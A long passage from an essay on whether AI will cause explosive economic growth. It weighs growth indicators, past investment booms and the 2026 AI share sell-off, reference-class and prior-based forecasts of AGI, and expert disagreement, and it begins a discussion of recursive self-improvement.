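| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods whose prices fall fastest | It shifts slightly away from them | No |
| Total factor productivity speeds up | It grew 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | No |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Yes |
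| Capital goods get cheaper at a rising rate | Prices relative to wages fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% after 2000 | No |
| Capital grows rapidly relative to output | The ratio fell slowly | No |
| Information makes up more of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wages rise faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | No |

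Two of the seven tests were positive, but even those put a singularity far in the future. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, once capital takes about 80 percent of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent pace, that would happen around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share. Both dates come from extending past trends, so they leave out the acceleration that the tests were meant to detect.

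The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a monthly successor to these tests, described in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). It kept three of the six indicators in Nordhaus's 2021 version. It dropped the ratio of capital to output, among others, because capital that no longer needed workers might produce so much that the ratio fell. That makes one of the five failures in the table hard to interpret. The lab added other measures, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. For each, it simulated how the figures would have varied if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A result higher than 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one higher than 80 percent counts as mild evidence.

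In July 2026, two of the twelve indicators showed strong evidence of a break, four showed mild evidence and six showed none. In May, seven had shown none, according to the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). By chance alone, two or three of the twelve should show at least mild evidence, and six did. But the two with strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, were already rising when Nordhaus ran his tests. Growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity showed no break.

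The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, is more hopeful about productivity. He estimated that American labour productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He based this on the economy having kept growing while employers added only 181,000 jobs. The increase would be a large improvement if it lasted, but it covers a single year. Explosive growth would mean at least 15 percent a year.

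Tests like these would also give little warning. In Hanson's illustration of a future jump, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value in the year before anyone notices, and by 6 percent the next year, say from 3 percent to 3.2 percent. Six years after the first signs, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. The indicators are therefore good evidence that no explosion is under way, but much weaker evidence about the next ten years.

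### Why present growth can't last

Karnofsky argues that we live in an unusual time without relying on a theory of growth. At 2 percent a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. People might find ways to create value with less material, but Karnofsky thinks that supporting whole civilisations on single atoms would itself change human life beyond recognition.

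Growth at today's rate began only two or three centuries ago and can last for at most about 82 more, which makes the present a very unusual period in human history. Karnofsky sees three ways this period could end: growth could fade, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could accelerate until the economy reaches its physical limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years.

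We can't work out from the arithmetic which of these will happen, or when. Suppose growth is 2 percent a year this century and halves each century after that. The economy would level off at about 53 times its present size without anyone living through a break.

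## What do the dot-com bubble and earlier booms show?

Ten thousand years of output figures are too coarse to show what one technology will do, so many sceptics instead compare AI with the investment booms that followed earlier inventions. In their account, investors correctly see that a new technology is important, but promoters then promise too much too soon. Companies raise money on those promises and build more than customers will pay for, and share prices collapse when the profits don't arrive. The technology survives the crash and becomes an ordinary, useful part of life. On this view, AI will follow the same course, and the talk of superintelligence belongs to the stage of inflated promises.

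The argument from past bubbles is that AI companies' shares will crash and that AI will end up about as remarkable as broadband. Most of the evidence is about the shares, but forecasters mostly want to know about the technology.

### Railways, the internet and the AI winters

In 1846, the British Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new railway. Companies never built roughly a third of the lines Parliament approved during the boom, and by 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. According to a column in The Indian Express (2026), railway investment reached 6.7 percent of national income at the height of the boom, and 90 percent of the infrastructure eventually became part of the British rail system. The AI boom is smaller relative to the economy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan more than $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Global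 Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). That is about 2.3 percent of America's roughly $32 trillion output.

The dot-com boom is the most common comparison. The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, and more than half of the listed dot-com companies had failed by 2004. Cisco was a real business, making the routers that direct internet traffic, but its shares regained their March 2000 high only in December 2025. Someone who bought at the peak, correctly believing that the world would need many routers, waited more than 25 years to get their money back. The fibre-optic cables laid during the boom remained, and the excess capacity made internet access cheap for everyone else.

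AI has also had two crashes of its own, the "AI winters", which support the sceptics' case better because the technology itself disappointed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The programs of the time solved puzzles by searching through possible moves, which works only when the puzzle is small. With ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 paths and a twenty-step problem has 100 billion billion. The mathematician James Lighthill made this criticism in a 1973 report for the British research council, and Britain then stopped funding AI at most of its universities. The American defence research agency cut its grants at about the same time.

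The second boom came from expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to put together customers' orders and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. The AI industry's sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But the rules were expensive to write and keep up to date, and the programs failed on cases that nobody had foreseen. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and for years afterwards many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" when applying for funding.

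The AI winters are a good reason to distrust confident dates from AI researchers. They are a weaker guide to what happens next, because the programs of 1973 and 1987 failed to do what their backers had promised, while today's models already do work that people pay for on a large scale. A third winter could still come if the models stopped improving. Investors could also lose confidence while the models kept improving, as happened with the internet in 2000.

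### The sell-off of 2026

Something like that may have begun. Between March and June 2026 the share price of Micron, which makes memory chips, almost quadrupled, and then it fell by more than half. Chip companies' shares in general doubled and then fell 43 percent. In early November, after voters in the midterm elections had backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4 percent (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). On 20 November it fell another 3.7 percent, to more than 10 percent below its record of 6 October, and the main Japanese and South Korean indexes fell by over 5 percent (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026). On 4 December the S&P 500 lost another 1.47 percent and closed at 7,297. Oracle, which rents computing power to AI companies, dropped to its lowest price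 in more than three years (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026).

In Mint (2026), the Wall Street Journal columnist James Mackintosh compared how far technology companies that traded in both booms fell from the year's high.

| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
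| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall is 52 percent for 2000 and 51 percent for 2026. The list leaves out the dot-coms that went bankrupt, so it understates how bad the earlier crash was. The S&P 500 fell almost 15 percent from its high by the end of 2000, against 12 percent in 2026. The year 2001 was much worse, because the bust helped to bring on a recession. At the end of November 2026 the American economy still looked healthy, and Mackintosh thought it plausible that a larger bubble was deflating, though impossible to know.

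His main worry was that the boom feeds itself. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and is a customer of CoreWeave, a data-centre company in which Nvidia owns shares. If Nvidia puts $10 billion into a customer that spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia can report $10 billion of sales although nobody outside the circle has yet paid for anything. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American housing before the 2008 crash, argues that the dealers fund almost all of Nvidia's customers and that the true final demand is "ridiculously small". The loop also works in reverse. If share prices fall, companies cut their spending, their suppliers earn less, and lenders take losses.

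Anthropic's stock market listing shows why share prices are weak evidence of what AI will do. The company sold shares at $83 each on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. It was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. The shares fell 9.1 percent the next day and at one point traded below $83, but by 3 December they were 45 percent above that price. Nothing learned about AI in those two weeks could justify such a swing in a forecast of what the technology will do.

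### Is AI revenue still growing?

Commentators say both that AI revenue is soaring and that it has gone flat. They are mostly talking about different companies and different months.

| Revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | about $12.4 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | almost $17 billion | about $10 billion |

The first-half figure for OpenAI combines $5.7 billion in the first quarter with about $6.7 billion in the second. The second-quarter figure is calculated from the third quarter, when OpenAI grew about 50 percent to $10 billion. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic took in almost as much from July to September as in the previous six months. Anthropic had taken in only $4.6 billion in all of 2025.

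AI revenue grew extremely fast until September, but then growth stalled at OpenAI, one of the two biggest sellers. Its annualised revenue, which adds current subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, was $50 billion for September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, and $50 billion again at the end of November. The company had expected nearly a quarter more. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) attributes much of the shortfall to the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Two flat months at one company are not enough to show that the industry has stopped growing, particularly if some of OpenAI's customers went to Anthropic.

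Sceptics also misread Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Of the $80.7 billion it lost in the first half, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The charge grows when the company becomes more valuable, and it involves no cash payment. Anthropic's operating loss for that half was $693 million, and its operations brought in more cash than they used.

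The stronger case for a bubble compares revenue with what companies are spending. In *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026), Bernstein, formerly President Biden's chief economic adviser, says the industry has spent more than $1 trillion on capital projects since 2024 and plans about $6 trillion through 2030. Revenue so far is a little under $300 billion, and Bernstein thinks it needs to be between $2 trillion and $3 trillion. His estimate is reasonable, because chips wear out after five or six years, and earning back $6 trillion over six years with a 10 percent return takes about $1.4 trillion a year, before paying for electricity, staff or research. Buildings last longer than chips, which lowers the figure somewhat.

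If both of Bernstein's numbers are annual, revenue has to rise seven- to tenfold. At 50 percent growth a year, that would take five or six years, by which time the chips would be worn out. If revenue tripled every year, it would take about two.

Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, thinks the outcome of the AI boom depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose the price of a given amount of AI work falls by 90 percent. If customers then buy twenty times as much, revenue doubles, and the elasticity is about 1.3. If they buy only five times as much, revenue halves, and the elasticity is about 0.7. Quiggin expects AI to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, so that most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. He considers this a little more plausible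 than AI taking over the economy, but says nobody can be sure.

### How often do booms end in a crash?

The Nobel prize-winning economist Eugene Fama doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense, because nobody has shown how to recognise one before it bursts. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested his claim on American shares from 1926 to 2014. They looked for industries whose shares had risen steeply over two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. They counted a crash if the shares fell at least 40 percent from a peak within the next two years.

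| Rise over two years | American cases | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry, any two years | (base rate) | 14% |
| 100% or more | 40 | 21 (53%) |
| 150% or more | 15 | 12 (80%) |

Outside the United States, 51 industries rose by 150 percent or more, and two-thirds of them crashed. A very steep rise is therefore a warning of a crash, but it is much less useful for deciding when to sell. In the 40 American cases, shares were on average no higher or lower two years later, because gains in the industries that kept rising offset losses in those that crashed. Even in the industries that crashed, prices rose another 30 percent on average before the peak. Health-care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65 percent a year for three more years.

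The fifteen cases were also not independent, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Even if they had been independent, the true crash rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 52 to 96 percent. Greenwood and colleagues count the dot-com boom four times among their 40 cases, because software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment are separate industries in their data. Several of the other cases belong to the single boom that ended in 1929.

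One of their findings undermines a common defence of AI shares. In the American data, fast sales growth didn't help to identify which industries would escape a crash, although it had some predictive value abroad. Better warning signs were rising volatility, heavy issuance of new shares, new companies outperforming old ones, and prices that climbed faster and faster. So Anthropic's growth is real, but it doesn't protect its shareholders. By the 40 percent measure, the 43 percent fall in chip companies' shares is already a crash.

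### The hype cycle

Many people know the boom argument from the "hype cycle" charts published by the consulting firm Gartner, in which expectations for a new technology go through five phases. A breakthrough triggers interest, expectations climb to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and slowly recover, and the technology settles on a "plateau of productivity". The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the chart in 1995. She recalled for *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter on how companies manage hype, that it was originally "an adopter beware type of message". Companies later used it to choose when to invest.

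The chart has done badly when people have checked it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the records didn't fit it consistently. The investment firm Icon Ventures reviewed twenty years of the charts and judged that their predictions had held up "not that well". The technology critic David Gerard objects that the chart isn't based on empirical studies and doesn't account for technologies that don't follow the cycle. He also says that people with a failed product like the chart because it implies that success is coming.

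Technologies that never recover from a slump matter most for forecasting, but a sample of technologies still in use leaves them out. Expert systems, for example, went through the hype cycle's trough but never reached much of a plateau. The hype cycle is no better as an argument against a singularity, because it assumes that every successful technology ends in ordinary use, and people disagree about whether AI will.

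### What would a crash change?

A crash means that investors paid more than a technology's owners were going to earn, which is very weak evidence about how much the technology matters. Car, chemical and electrical companies all crashed after 1929, but Gordon counts the car and electricity among the inventions that transformed American life by 1970. Coal shares crashed in 2008 with no new invention involved. Krugman interprets the dot-com years as showing that the internet was a very big technology whose biggest spenders captured little of the gain. Its enthusiasts were largely right about its importance but wrong about how soon the profits would come and who would get them.

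A crash would be slightly stronger evidence against superintelligence arriving very soon, because a company on the verge of it should find it easy to sell its products. Suppose AI shares have a 60 percent chance of crashing if superintelligence is far away and a 30 percent chance if it is near. A forecaster who gave imminent superintelligence a 10 percent chance should then lower it to about 5 percent after a crash. A forecaster considering the next forty years would hardly need to change their estimate.

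High prices don't prove much either. Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economic adviser, told Krugman that investors could be paying for a small chance of an enormous success. For example, if a company had a 90 percent chance of being worth $0.5 trillion and a 10 percent chance of being worth $15 trillion, its average value would be $1.95 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth after its first day. Investors could pay that price while thinking the company would probably be worth far less. Interest rates are a better guide to whether investors expect explosive growth, since they reflect expectations about the whole economy. Furman is also cautious about declaring bubbles. He called one in Tesla's shares in April 2017, and they have since risen about 2,000 percent.

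A crash could still affect AI itself by cutting the money for computing. The bond manager PIMCO estimates that the largest cloud companies will put about 94 percent of the cash from their operations into capital spending in 2026 and 2027, compared with 40 percent in 2023. Global Rift reports that Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have borrowed $326 billion this year, three times as much as last year. This leaves them dependent on lenders, who can change their minds. Forecasters expected the five largest providers to spend about $690 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027, a rise of 26 percent. If spending instead halved in 2027 and then grew by 26 percent a year, it would not return to its 2026 level until 2030. Forecasts of superintelligence by 2029 that rely on ever more computing would then have to be pushed back by several years.

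AI would probably continue in the meantime. The chips already in data centres would keep running, probably at lower prices, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of them. But the infrastructure left by this boom would not last as long as that of earlier ones. Victorian railway lines were still useful a century later, while most of the chips that companies bought in 2026 will be worn out by about 2032.

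### The internet's ten good years

The productivity record of the internet years also supports the sceptics. American output per hour had grown by about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s. Computers were in offices for a long time before that changed, much as factories had electricity for decades before it raised their output. Growth rose to nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, then fell back to about 1.5 percent. The crash didn't end the faster growth, which lasted about two years after share prices hit bottom. The usual explanation for the slowdown is that companies had by then made most of the easy changes, such as moving their stock records and orders online.

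Ten years at the higher rate left output per hour about 15 percent above where it would otherwise have been. The gain lasted after growth slowed again. An economy growing at 15 percent a year instead of 3 would make the same gain in about fifteen months. Attributing the whole 15 percent gain to the internet is generous, though the output figures leave out much of what people enjoy for free, such as search and video calls.

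A sceptic can therefore accept that AI will matter as much as the internet, or even several times as much, and still not expect explosive growth. Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7 percent for American productivity growth in 2025 is about what the internet delivered at its best, so it doesn't show whether AI will have effects like the internet's or lead to explosive growth. The comparison with the internet would fail if AI could do most research by itself. The internet made it easier for scientists to share their ideas, but people still had to come up with them, and the easy gains ran out.

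## How should a forecaster choose what to compare AI with?

A forecaster who compares AI with the internet will expect ten years of good economic growth, while one who compares it with farming will expect growth to become many times faster. Both are taking an outside view and can support their forecasts with history, so they need a way to choose between the comparisons or combine them. The outside view comes from psychology and the planning of big building projects, where choosing a comparison is fairly easy.

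### Why it works for roads

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped to write a curriculum for Israeli high schools. His colleagues guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The expert saw no reason to think that this team was any better. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

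In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg describes a procedure called reference-class forecasting. A forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were spread, and places the new project within that spread. Of the 172 finished British road projects Flyvbjerg used, four-fifths had overrun their budgets by 32 percent or less, so a planner who estimates £100 million and wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget should ask for £132 million.

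The method works because the errors it corrects are mostly in the same direction. Rail projects cost 44.7 percent more than forecast on average, and forecasts had not improved over the 70 years covered by Flyvbjerg's cost data. If poor data caused the errors, about as many projects would come in under budget as over it. He blames optimism and planners who deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved. Comparing a new project with a class of past ones avoids both problems, because nobody has to imagine how the new one will go. This is a good reason to use outside views of AI, since many of the people who know most about it work for companies that raise money on its prospects.

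But Flyvbjerg admits that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that the right class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Forecasters don't have 172 finished cases of anything much like AI. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), he and his colleagues describe choosing the class as "both art and science", and finding good data as the hardest part of the work.

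### Four classes, four answers

A forecaster with only a few cases can use a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened in s cases out of n, the chance that it happens in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Adding the 1 and the 2 stops a few cases from producing certainty. Here is the rule applied to four classes that people compare AI with, using a round 100 for the number of announced apocalypses.

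| Class | Cases | Fundamental breaks | Chance that AI brings one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced apocalypses | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| General-purpose technologies since the first factories (electricity, the engine, the computer, the internet) | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Changes of growth mode | 2 | 2 | 75% |

Each of these classes has a flaw. Nobody would be left to record a correct prophecy of human extinction, so the record would show only failures even if some prophets reasoned well. For general-purpose technologies, the estimate depends on which ones count as breaks. Someone who thinks electricity transformed life as much as the first factories did would count one break in four and get 33 percent. Our own species is the only case of a more intelligent one, and mammoths did not design humans or decide how to use them, as people do with AI.

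The growth-mode class has the worst flaw, because it contains only successes. The printing press isn't in it, since the world's growth rate didn't jump when printing spread. So the 75 percent shows only that a change in the growth mode changes growth, and the forecaster still has to decide whether AI is such a change.

Critics call the resulting disputes "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to the internet, the other to the extinction of the mammoths, and Flyvbjerg's procedure includes no way to decide which comparison is better.

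### Hanson, Yudkowsky and a banned phrase

The best-known debate on this question took place on a blog in 2008, between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Both expected enormous change. Hanson based his forecast on the earlier jumps in growth, and expected the gains from AI to spread across the whole economy. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, and he thought farming and industry were poor guides to a mind that could redesign itself. Hanson replied that we should trust a theory about an unprecedented event only if its concepts have already worked on many familiar cases.

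Yudkowsky has also objected that much of what people call reference-class forecasting is only analogy. A real reference class needs more cases and a closer resemblance. By that standard, he was right that Hanson's two jumps are only an analogy. But Yudkowsky's own theory of self-improvement had no past cases to support it, so Hanson's demand for tested ideas was fair too.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed in *Taboo “Outside View”* that people stop using the term “outside view” and instead name the method they are actually using. He had heard the term applied to extending a trend, trusting the majority, averaging several methods, and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he thought the others borrowed the good reputation that reference classes had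 earned in forecasting research.

One reviewer objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and nobody gives those up. Another reader found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, so long as nobody assumed that one was better. The milder version of Kokotajlo's advice, to ask what somebody means by "outside view", seems right. Asking this exposes a weakness in Williams's starting prior that crazy things rarely happen. That prior is a sensible habit of mind, but nobody can put a number on it without a list of crazy forecasts and their results.

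### Seventy years without success

Laplace's rule can also estimate when something will happen. AI research began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and 70 years later nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), if that means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. If each year counts as a failed attempt, the chance of another failure is 71/72 next year, 72/73 the year after, and so on up to 80/81 in the tenth year. Nearly everything cancels when these fractions are multiplied, leaving a 71/81 chance of ten more failures, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or about 12 percent.

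The answer depends on when the count begins. If serious attempts began only in 2000, when by some estimates enough computing power to match a brain first became affordable, there have been 26 failures and the chance is 27 percent.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found a more serious problem. Before any evidence comes in, Laplace's rule gives every attempt an even chance of success. A forecaster using it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50 percent within a year and 91 percent within ten, which is unreasonably high for an ambitious research project. Davidson instead chose a more sensible chance for the first year, 1/N, and added one to the denominator after each failed year. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/(N + 79). Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2.

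Davidson used four reference classes to choose N and judged how informative each one was. The last column below shows the formula's result for the ten years after 2026.

| Class | First-year chance | How informative | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | about 1/300, on a cautious reading | Most | 2.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | Somewhat | below 4.8% |
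| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | Weakly | below 5.6% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | Least | 4.0% |

Davidson settled on about 1/300. He stressed that all four arguments were weak and that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

His figures also weaken a popular sceptical argument, that researchers have promised AGI since the 1950s and never delivered. If you thought in 1956 that AGI had a 1 in 300 chance of arriving each year, 70 years without it would lower your estimate only to 1 in 370. To be very confident now that AGI is far away, you need to have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

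### Changing the clock

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort, because a year in which a few dozen people work on AI counts as much as one in which many thousands do. Davidson therefore also tried defining an attempt as a 1 percent increase either in all the research ever done on AI or in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single system. When research or computing grows quickly, one year contains many attempts.

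| What counts as an attempt | Chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| 1 percent more research | 8% |
| 1 percent more computing | 15% |

He gave each clock a weight of 30 percent and the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that AGI can never be built. The combined chance was about 8 percent. Other weights and starting points he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent.

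The computing used to train AI has grown faster than he allowed for. His cautious case assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than that.

A reader commenting on the research group Epoch AI's 2022 guide, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, called Davidson's framework "useless" because research has no clear first attempt. Davidson answers that the attempts are only a device, and that the results come from the numbers people put in. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of his own model's.

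The framework's omissions matter more. Davidson asks readers to imagine going into isolation in 1956 and hearing each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. They would know nothing of the Riemann hypothesis or of agents that write software. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high because AI was then so far from AGI, but in 2026 it probably makes them too low. His 8 percent is best used as a starting point, and it concerns only what AI can do. To estimate the chance of explosive growth, a forecaster must multiply it by the chance that AGI would cause such growth, which economists disagree about at least as much.

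### Two groups who read the same arguments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists. One task was to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert said 25 percent.

The organisers paid people to explain their reasoning well and to predict what the other group would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side on the tournament's main questions. On growth, the gap widened as the superforecasters' forecast fell to 2.5 percent and the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent.

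Both figures lie well inside the range of priors that come from treating a lifetime as a share of history. Measuring history by progress and extending Alexander's rate to 2100 gives a 44 percent chance of a jump in growth, while measuring it by years gives about 0.05 percent. The two groups were also about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

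Perhaps four months spread over dozens of topics was too little time. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks to discuss AI alone. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so the results bear on growth only indirectly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4, which the sceptics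 had not argued.

The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so we should expect some stubbornness. But the two groups gave similar odds that AI would exceed people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics at 90 percent and the worried group at 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

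Each group started from one of the classes in the first table, or something close to it. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began with the record of more intelligent species, in particular the extinction of large mammals on most continents after people arrived.

### Are the arguments just weak?

In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), a writer on the sceptical side explains these failures by saying that "our arguments are weak". People should change their minds only as far as the evidence requires, and no argument about explosive growth gives them reason to change much. For example, a recent model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti produces growth above 20 percent a year on some assumptions and business as usual on others. People therefore fall back on their starting beliefs,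 which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose one person starts at 1 percent and another at 30 percent, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming than if it is not. They should move to about 3 percent and 56 percent. Only far stronger evidence would bring them together.

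But a shared argument can also fail because people disagree about its strength. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. In the comments on the institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a departure from precedent has to offer a longer argument, because the other side can point to the record. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, whoever has to make them.

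Another, more hopeful explanation is that the two sides hold different assumptions that events can test. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, traces the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions and argues that each already yields testable predictions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap to disagreement over whether production bottlenecks will seriously limit growth.

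These explanations fit together, because someone who has experienced slow change will find severe bottlenecks plausible and will assume them when a model allows either severe or mild ones. So Asterisk's writer is probably right about why the debates of 2022 and 2023 changed so few minds. But the evidence may not stay weak, because the severity of the bottlenecks is an empirical question that companies are now testing.

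### Weights that other people can argue with

A forecaster has to choose a class, but can be open about the choice. Davidson's report is a good example, because he used several classes, published his weights and invited readers to replace them. A forecaster could do the same with the four classes in the first table, for instance by giving 60 percent of the weight to general-purpose technologies, 20 to announced apocalypses, 15 to changes of growth mode and 5 to the arrival of a more intelligent species. The chance that AI brings a fundamental break, at whatever date, would then be about 25 percent.

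More than 11 of those 25 points come from the growth-mode class, which has only 15 percent of the weight. This breakdown is more useful than another argument over whether AI is really like electricity, because it shows critics where to object and the forecaster which number most needs defending.

It also helps to write down beforehand what would change the weights, and by how much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests two triggers for planners who expect AGI to be a long way off: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event should change a forecast of AI's abilities, but it should change a forecast of explosive growth less, unless output or productivity also begins to climb.

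The forecaster in the example might decide to move 30 points of weight from general-purpose technologies to changes of growth mode if AI did most AI research and progress then became several times faster. That would raise the chance of a break from 25 to 42 percent. If AI did most of the research and progress barely sped up, the growth-mode class should lose weight instead, because the strongest reason to put AI in that class is that machines could supply new ideas faster than people can.

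## Can AI that improves AI set off a runaway?

AI companies want ways to build better AI to be among the first ideas their models produce. If each improvement makes the next one easier, progress will speed up and machines may soon far surpass people. Most sceptics of an intelligence explosion argue that each improvement makes the next one harder. In that case, progress might slow down even if AI took over all of its own research. These arguments are about how fast AI's abilities grow, so they apply only indirectly to the economy.

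### What the argument assumes

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. But whether one follows also depends on how large each improvement is. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and designs one that scores 150, which designs one that scores 175. If each gain is half the one before, the machines go on improving for ever but never reach 200. Walsh used this kind of sum to show that a machine could improve itself endlessly without becoming much more intelligent.

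Chalmers filled the gap with what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the gains compound, and intelligence grows more than tenfold in 25 generations. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

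Thorstad replied that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. A sceptic can accept that gains were once proportionate and still doubt that they will stay proportionate through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also thought Chalmers had confused intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, and Turing's own machines could not design anything.

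Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the argument as a formula:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty

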